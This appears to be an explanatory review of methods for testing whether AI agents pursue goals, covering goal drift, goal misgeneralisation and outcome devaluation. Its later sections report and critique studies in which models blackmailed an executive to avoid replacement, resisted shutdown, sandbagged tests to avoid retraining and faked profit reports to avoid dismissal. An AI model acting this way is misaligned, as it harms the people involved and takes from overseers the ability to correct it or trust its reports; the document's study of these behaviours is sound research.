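*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right shape to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would set a different price after learning that its customers were more sensitive to price.

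Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but on the ice it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

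Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, which is lower than the probability for going right, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, the success probabilities for left and right swap, and the mouse should go left.

A program trained by trial and error could control the mouse. If its training stopped before the odds changed, and it cannot observe where the cheese is or learn from its failures, it will keep going right and find the cheese only 30% of the time. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this program is not an agent. If the experimenter trains a copy from the same starting point with the new odds, that copy will learn to go left. The program and its training process together adapt to the change, so the combined system is an agent.

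A system qualifies as an agent more easily when its training process is counted as part of it. A thermostat keeps switching the heater on in a cold room even after someone rewires the heater to blow cold air. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They consider this an insight because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

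Retraining also gives only limited evidence about a finished model. If a retrained copy goes left, this shows that training favours getting the cheese, but the original model might still be following a fixed habit of going right. Adams's heavily trained rats likewise began pressing less only after the food came back and they could learn from it. The experimenter can credit the finished model with the goal only after seeing it adapt without further training.

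A language model can sometimes adapt even though its weights are frozen during a run. If its context includes the news that the cheese has moved, it may go left at once. The business-software agent also adapts without training, by revising its list of rules. Whether a frozen model passes the test depends on whether it can detect the change and whether its memory counts as part of the system.

Retrained copies can still help separate a goal from a means of reaching it. Kenton and colleagues suggest cutting the link between the two. Suppose the mouse now receives cheese equally often wherever it stands, and the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. A copy trained to reach the right-hand square for its own sake would learn to choose left in order to slide right, while a copy trained to get cheese would have no reason to adjust.

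### Drift during a long run

An agent with frozen weights can still behave differently at the end of a run than at the start. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by having four language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, and later messages favoured a competing one, such as cutting carbon emissions. These messages included news stories praising rival funds and emails complaining about strategy, but none directly told the agent to change its goal.

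The baseline was the same model with the same goal and no such pressure. If the baseline model put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal, and the pressured agent put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. When the instructions stated the profit goal plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

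The models did worse when they had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. Arike and colleagues told the agents to make money first and then go back to reducing emissions, and most drifted further from the second goal the longer they had spent on the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, never buying shares that conflicted with its goal in 240 such runs, although in the hardest ones it sometimes failed to sell those it already had.

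To test whether the length of the context caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one meaningless token repeated many times. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own record. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

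*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a 30-step run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, now drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Since each model had the same weights in both cases, the record in its context must have caused the difference.

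A model's record of its own earlier actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An experimenter who saw only the last ten steps might have concluded that these models had a profit goal of their own. Running the new instruction in a fresh conversation could have tested that conclusion.

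Drift does not always mean that a model's goal has changed. In one experiment, the models put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the environmental shares they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the models to use the whole budget. But GPT-5-mini, which drifted under vaguer instructions, stopped drifting when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing shares, so it had probably misunderstood the task.

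An agent can also lose track of its goal when the text describing it is no longer in the context. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent software now routinely *compacts* the context, replacing it with a shorter version well before it is full. In one series of training runs in *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long computer tasks, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents were left with only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, so the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone counting turns might have mistaken this repetition for persistence.

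A model can also stop using information that is still in its context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second agent that kept notes and occasionally reminded the first of something relevant. The first agent's weights and software stayed the same, but its success rate rose by 8.3 percentage points on one set of tasks and 6.8 on another. At least some of its failures without the reminders came from overlooking information it had already received.

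A single long run is a poor guide to what the same model would do in the next one, even from an identical start. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, in some runs for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and those runs rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the context was, so memory does not explain every breakdown.

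### What a reset can leave behind

A new chat can carry over information from earlier ones if the software loads a memory file when the conversation opens. An agent might avoid the eastern aisle because it noted yesterday that a shelf was blocking the aisle, and the experimenter would see an unexplained preference for other routes. Experimenters can prevent this by emptying the memory folder before each run, unless they are studying the memory itself.

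A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the default settings without changing the model's name. If an experimenter runs the baseline in March and the altered condition in April, a change made between the two runs could look like an effect of the experiment. Alternating the two conditions on the same day protects the comparison, but it does not help someone who wants to repeat the test a year later. Schulz and Scheuber ask researchers to publish the version of every model they use, along with the prompts, the number of runs and the setting that controls randomness. Downloading the weights is safer where the owner allows it, because nobody else can then alter the copy.

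Resetting an agent does not undo what it has done to real systems outside the test. If the agent sent an email, the recipient still has it after the reset and may remember it. In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations, and resetting the agents could not reverse the effects there. To repeat a situation exactly, experimenters have to build it in an environment that they can save and restore, and that gives the agent no way to act on anything outside it.

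## Changing the environment while the agent stays the same

After returning a system to the same starting point, an experimenter has to decide what to change in its environment. Most experiments on goals use one of six changes. The table applies each change to the warehouse robot, with a charged battery as the candidate goal. The last column gives an explanation of the robot's behavior that the change would rule out if the robot did what that goal requires.

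| Change | In the warehouse | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target | The dock moves to the north wall | The robot drives in a fixed direction |
| Block the usual route | A shelf closes the eastern aisle | It repeats a fixed series of moves |
| Make the outcome worthless | The battery is already full | It docks for the sake of docking |
| Break the link between action and outcome | The whole floor charges the battery | It docks out of habit, whatever docking brings |
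| Add a decoy | A second orange lamp hangs where there is no dock | It heads for the nearest lamp |
| Transform the layout without changing its difficulty | The new warehouse is a mirror image of the old one | It favours one side of the building |

A change can also remove more than the experimenter intended. A full battery switches off the low-battery warning, so a habit triggered by the warning would disappear too. The experimenter could check for this by giving the robot a full battery and a false warning.

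A system can pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the *successor representation*, which stores where each action tends to lead and, separately, what each place is worth. Suppose the robot has stored a 90% chance that driving east leads to the dock, and a value of 10 points for the dock. Driving east is then worth 9 points. If the dock becomes worthless, so does driving east, and the robot stops going without having worked out a route. But if a shelf blocks the eastern aisle, the stored 90% is out of date, and the robot keeps driving into the shelf until experience corrects that figure. The early rat experiments changed only the value of the food, so they could not distinguish this mechanism from planning. An experimenter can distinguish them by both devaluing the outcome and blocking the route.

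### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind moved the target, a coin in the video game CoinRun. In this simple game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by trial and error, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A later study of the same problem, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps for similar training.

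Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but used it for something other than what training had rewarded. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The training could not have prevented it, because an agent trying to get coins would have earned the same points during training as one trying to go right.

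The agent's score alone could have misled the researchers. In the 2023 study, an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which looks like a moderately strong interest in coins. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The researchers thought the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Their agent hit the visible coin somewhat more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

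When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere, and more random placement helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more varied training. It kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

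The agent that ignored the coin might have been trying to go right or trying to reach the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so going right was the better description of its goal.

The agent's internal estimates suggested a different answer. It was trained with an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was in sight. Someone looking inside the network for the agent's goal could therefore have concluded that it was to reach the wall. But the critic does not choose the moves during play, and the actor had learned something else.

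Two other games from the same paper show that one reward can allow several proxies. In the first, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, although training had given it equal reason to follow colour and shape. In the second, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training but plentiful in the test. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Collecting keys had been a means to opening chests, but the agent now did it even when it gained nothing.

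### When an outcome counts as intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can be applied to the coin. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want the fire if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

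Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 points to her and the money is worth 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 4. She would still give, so no single benefit passes the test. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would not give.

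The formal definition handles this by fixing a set of outcomes together. Write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for an alternative, and Y for the set of outcomes. The condition is:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when the outcomes in Y are what π would have made them

The set must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if anything is removed. For Alice, any two benefits form such a set, because 6 is less than 8 but more than 4. Every benefit belongs to one of these pairs, so she intended all three. The newsletter is not in any minimal set, because removing it never makes the condition fail.

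The full definition also allows an outcome to be fixed in some circumstances and not others. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommendation program that profits when people keep watching. It may intend a viewer to keep watching, but not when the viewer has fallen asleep with the app running, because its choice of video then makes no difference.

Because an observer usually does not know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after any change to its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. The test is closely related to giving a rat free food, because in both cases the agent's actions no longer affect whether the outcome occurs.

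Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to the two kinds of CoinRun agent. The first was trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin is placed directly in front of this agent, it still carries on to the end. Securing the coin does not change its policy, so it did not intend to get the coin. Strictly, the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because checking every combination of reasons is impractical. The second agent, trained with coins in varied places, stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

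This verdict is probably right, but placing a coin within reach doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. In training, touching the coin also ended the level. If the test levels had the same rule, an agent that touched the coin would have had no chance to show whether it would have carried on. Giving the agent the coin at the start and letting the level continue would match the definition more closely. The second agent's pursuit of coins wherever they lay is better evidence of its goal than its stopping.

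With a language model, an experimenter can fix an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By the definition, it intended him to get medical help. In another demonstration, GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". It stops trying once the user has said "banana", but keeps trying if the user says "apple".

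In a third demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies, strangely, that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have made avoiding harm more important relative to being helpful. Either way, the sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever GPT-4 did. Any change that an experimenter makes by telling the model something could also have unintended effects. Changing a map avoids some of this problem, because the experimenter can move things without commenting on them.

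### Mirrored grids and useless keys

The grid experiment with GPT-OSS-20B took this approach. Arghal and colleagues used square grids of five sizes, from 7 to 15 squares a side, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. The model saw the whole grid at every step, so a wrong move could not be due to poor memory or a need to explore. A run ended when the model had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required.

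The model was less accurate on larger grids and on grids with denser walls, so moving the goal further away would worsen its performance even if it pursued the goal just as strongly. To avoid this, Arghal and colleagues changed the grids in four ways that kept the size, wall density and length of the shortest route the same. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, and transposed it (exchanged rows and columns). They found no significant difference between each grid and its transformed versions on any of their measures.

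That result counts against several simple explanations. A model that preferred going up, or that did well only when the goal lay in a familiar corner, should have done worse on some of the altered grids. But the tests may have missed a real difference, and they measured how well the model moved rather than what it was moving towards. A system that headed for the symbol marking the goal, regardless of its instructions, would pass all four tests.

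The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. These results need baselines, as the coin results did. Some good routes may cross the key's square anyway, and a random non-optimal move might go towards the key about half the time. Non-optimal moves were also rare, at less than 3% of all moves.

Another grid made the comparison fairer by offering two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. With no preference between the routes, it would have done so about half the time, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance in about 100 runs. To check whether the model favoured that route for some other reason, Arghal and colleagues ran matching grids without a key. The model's paths with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average. Its success rate was 75.5% without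 the key and 71.4% with it, a difference that could be chance. The key seems to have influenced the choice of route without replacing the goal.

Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone cannot determine what goal a system is pursuing. Inaccurate maps are one problem. Another is that a model with a different goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves that goal. Moving the goal square, even many times, will not reveal a hidden goal that leads to the same moves.

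Probes of the model's internal activity labelled about 70% of the squares correctly, rising to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. Simpler, linear probes labelled only 39.1% correctly on those grids, so the information was present but took some computation to extract. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a second kind of probe, which predicted the model's next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seems to have shifted from representing the layout to representing what to do next.

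That probe had to predict ten moves at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to guess later moves. Before the model started reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the model had part of a plan before it began to write. But random guessing is easy to beat, because a route across a grid often repeats the same direction, and a probe can learn that pattern without finding a plan.

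Arghal and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty in the reconstructed maps by considering several likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one. The maps then accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grids did. The model may plan with a blurred map, as they believe, but considering more positions also makes more moves count as correct. The probing gives good evidence that the model represents where things are and what it will do next, and weaker evidence about what it is ultimately trying to reach.

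### Making an outcome worthless to an AI agent

The key in the grids had no use from the start of the run, whereas outcome devaluation requires something that the system has first learned to obtain. Schulz and Scheuber describe how to use outcome devaluation with an AI agent. They study compulsive behaviour, in which people keep acting to get outcomes that no longer have any value, but the same design can test whether an agent pursues a goal.

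The experimenter uses rewards to train identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, one briefly and another at length. As with the rats, the experimenter then makes one of the outcomes worthless and tests the copies without feedback. They can also save each trained copy and run it from that state both with and without the devaluation.

Suppose the agent has learned to earn red tokens with one response and blue tokens with another. The experimenter can make the red tokens worthless either by silently setting their reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that they are now worthless.

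The silent method is closer to making a rat ill away from the lever, because there is no sentence for the agent to follow. But it works only if the agent can learn from the separate phase. In most training, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights, and a model with frozen weights never receives it. Such a model would go on earning red tokens because it could not find out that anything had changed. The experimenter would need to check that the agent had learned of the change, for example by offering it a free choice between red and blue tokens.

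Telling the agent is much easier and works with frozen weights, because the news goes into the context. However, a language model could stop responding because it is imitating texts in which people give up working for worthless things, without having learned in training what the response was for. Schulz and Scheuber control for this with a *told copy*, which reads a description of the training but never undergoes it. If the told copy also stops responding for red tokens, the trained agent's behaviour is weak evidence of a learned goal.

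The agent could also keep responding because it is imitating human writing about habits that persist long after the rewards stop. Schulz and Scheuber therefore want more than behavioural evidence. One of their tests checks whether the agent retains the information about which response earns which token. Another disables the pathway in the network that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stops working for red tokens, the habit was in that pathway. The input is the same before and after, so the change cannot be a reaction to something the agent read. The test requires separating that pathway from the rest of the network, which may be difficult in a large language model.

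No published experiment appears to have taken a language model through the whole procedure of rewarded training, separate devaluation and a test without feedback, but some include parts of it. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* adapted tasks from experiments on people, including ones in which a reward changes, a connection changes or a detour becomes necessary. The models read about the environment instead of learning it through reward. They did well on a few tasks with simple structures, but on others they invented routes or went in loops. This work dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

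Other tests change an action's outcome but continue to give feedback. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and which one is rewarded changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives an agent several tools that do the same job and silently changes which of them work. These tests show how quickly a model adjusts when an action stops producing its outcome, but they cannot show whether the model was acting for that outcome, because a habit also weakens when each attempt fails.

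*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies the value of an outcome directly. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts in pairs of runs that differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, such as which group of people would have lives saved. Judges who did not know about the consequences compared the two texts. If a model works for outcomes it prefers, it should write a better text when the consequence is one it prefers. The researchers conclude that the models' preferences did not act as incentives in this way. However, the models had not previously learned to earn these outcomes, and a model that always writes as well as it can would show no difference, whatever it preferred.

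The experiment closest to devaluation replaces the agent's task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. At a chosen point in each run, they replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong, and left the rest of the context unchanged. For example, if the recorded shopper was about to select blue, the new task might require red. They replayed each case to confirm that the new task was still possible, then counted how often a model chose the old action anyway.

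They tested seven models on 458 such cases, before and during 800 steps of training on recorded runs. The tendency to repeat the old action rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In the household tasks, it rose from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B and from 1.0% to 18.9% for Qwen3-32B. The exception was Qwen3-4B in the shopping tasks, where the tendency fell from 10.0% to 8.6%.

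This resembles the rats that kept pressing the lever after long training, and each comparison here is between earlier and later versions of the same model. But the models learned to reproduce recorded actions and were not rewarded for an outcome. The test also gave them something new to do, whereas devaluation only removes a reason to do the old thing. The results show that an action came to depend less on the task, which is necessary for a habit, but they do not show that the action was ever aimed at an outcome.

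A model may also state the new task correctly but fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action. In one test, the model correctly wrote that two phones had to go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer. An experimenter who had only asked the model about its task would have concluded that it was pursuing the right goal.

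More capable models can also act without a usable task. Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment. It did so 99.7% of the time when its history made the next step obvious and 28.9% when there was still a choice to make. It may have reasonably guessed the task from what had already happened. Even so, when a run's history makes the next step this obvious, a correct action is poor evidence that the model acted because of the stated task.

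An agent may also persist because it is committed to an earlier decision, rather than out of habit. People tend to stick with a goal after a better one becomes available, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to a similar degree, while other models varied widely. If an agent keeps working for red tokens, testing what it knows about the tokens would not distinguish commitment from habit, but disabling the link from cue to response might.

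*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that could be a step towards silent devaluation in a model with frozen weights. During a game, the experimenter would alter the model's internal activity directly, pushing it in a positive direction after moves that reached gold and in a negative direction after moves that reached mould. The model would get no feedback in text. If the internal signals work as rewards, the model should learn to seek gold, then switch to seeking mould after the experimenter reverses the signals. Nobody has reported running this experiment. To turn it into a devaluation test, the experimenter would have to reverse the signals separately from the moves that trigger them, then switch them off while the model chooses its moves.

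## Changing one feature of a scenario to separate rival motives

A goal such as staying in operation has no location, so an experimenter cannot move it as one would move a coin. To test whether a language model has such a goal, researchers write a story in which the model plays a part, often a company's assistant, and see what it does. Much of this work concerns *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

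In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her admirers took this as evidence of language, but nobody had worked out how often such an apt pair of signs would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to talk with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and he may simply have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner.

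Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and crediting models with beliefs and desires that the results don't support. In one study of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), models gave wrong answers after the researchers told them to, which shows only that models follow instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting instructions, one about shutting down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, and no one would find that alarming.

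Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on several of the criticised studies, accepted much of this but replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because anyone can produce a behaviour by asking for it. One example may be enough to show that a model can do something, if the example is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls matter least in *red-teaming*, where researchers search for any failure, since a single failure refutes the claim that a model always behaves as intended. Hubinger also defended using words like "want". He argued that if a model plays a character who has desires, the words describe the character, and people mostly deal with the model's default character.

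Testing a claim about a model's motive requires controls, and copies of the model make good ones. The experimenter gives some copies a scenario in which someone plans to replace the model, and gives others the same scenario without the plan. If the model misbehaves to save itself, only the first group should misbehave, but if it misbehaves whenever it has the chance, both groups should.

### Blackmail with and without a threat

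*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, also included controls of this kind, although Hubinger classes the study as red-teaming. In its main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads that the company is turning to a global strategy, that an executive plans to replace the model with another that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Lynch and colleagues counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

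The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control version, where the company's plans did not conflict with the model's goal and nobody threatened to replace the model, blackmail fell to zero in almost all cases. In another version, the model still faced replacement, but by a model that shared its goal, and many models still blackmailed the executive. To test a goal conflict without a threat of replacement, the researchers used a different story in which the model could leak documents to a rival firm, and some models did.

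The emails in the control version also revealed the affair, so the models were not using compromising information whenever they found it. Something about the threat and the conflict made the difference. But this does not show that the models had a goal of surviving or protecting American industry. A planned replacement, a secret affair and a deadline also make a recognisable thriller plot, and a model continuing that plot would behave much the same way. Removing the threat removes both the possible motive and the plot, so the comparison cannot show which of them led to the behaviour.

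Summerfield and colleagues object that the story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as stated in the study's own supplementary material. Hubinger replied that the study had been prominently presented as a stress test. That is a fair defense of the study's purpose, but it means the 96% figure does not estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

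Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the suspicion that the model was only acting out what it recognized as a test. However, the experimenters chose which runs included a threat, while the model's own answers determined which runs were classed as real. Whatever led it to call a run real, such as paying closer attention to the executive's plans, could also have made blackmail more likely. The model may also have said one thing about the situation while acting on a different assumption.

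### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The research group Palisade found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that interferes might be trying to stay in existence, or it might think that finishing the problems comes first, since the user also asked for that.

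Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025). They ran each of several versions of the task 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clearer instructions should end the resistance if confusion caused it, whereas a model protecting itself should resist more when it has more to lose.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
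|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown notice arrives midway | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems; the shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how common resistance was, because the researchers counted any delay as non-compliance, even if the model eventually complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came last, over 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying in operation.

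The last row is good evidence for that conclusion, because a model that wanted to keep existing would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. The fourth row is weaker evidence. The instructions had already brought compliance to 100%, so a mild wish to survive would not have shown in the figures. A fall would have been easier to detect if the news about being wiped had been added to the second version, where compliance was 84%. The model may also not have believed the threat. In 33% of the original-version runs where it didn't comply at once, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

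Palisade's clarified instructions reduced models' resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than its own. In Palisade's trials, models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

In the discussion below the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have its own reason to resist. It may recognise that shutdown would stop it achieving its goals but care more about following instructions. Another person replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency. The critic answered that the general tendency would develop from resistance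 over particular tasks, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any task. Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and they too think a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. The remaining dispute is about how worrying such a drive would be in a more capable model with longer tasks, which the experiment did not test.

Confusion may also explain some sandbagging. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 an easy arithmetic test along with a document saying that a model scoring above 50% would be retrained to remove the skill and would not be deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. When the document threatened low scorers instead, R1 scored that low in only about 1% of runs, so poor arithmetic does not explain the earlier low scores.

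Although R1 seemed to be protecting itself, its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes scored low because it thought the testers wanted it to. The prompt had said that they wanted to find out whether R1 could be deployed. In a companion piece, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, the same two lead researchers, Gerson and Aditya, report that two versions of the prompt rewritten to correct this impression reduced R1's rate of low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%. The rate for o3 fell from 31.6% to zero, but Singh and colleagues are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

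### When one edit changes several things

Those rewritten versions did more than clarify what the testers wanted. One put a comment above the passage about retraining, saying it was for developers and models should ignore it. The other moved the passage into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. A model that cared about being retrained might have disregarded the passage because of the comment, or taken the note to mean that the passage no longer mattered. Both versions also removed the sentence about deployment and made the document longer, so they are less independent than two separate tests would be. Confusion remains the likelier explanation, since R1 often expressed it in writing, but the edits do not separate it from concern about retraining.

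The main weakness of this method is that when an experimenter changes one sentence, the model may infer several new things from it, any of which could alter its behaviour. For example, in *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's annual reports and told them they would be dismissed after repeated losses. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. In the last of three loss-making years, three of the models faked a profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five.

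A loss makes the threat of dismissal more immediate, but it also gives the model bad news to report, which people in company stories often hide. The loss-making years also came last, so a model that had already faked one report might have faked the next to match. Giving the model a loss to report without the threat of dismissal would separate faking to avoid dismissal from faking to hide bad news, and putting a loss-making year first would test the effect of order. With five runs per model, one run changes a rate by 20 percentage points.

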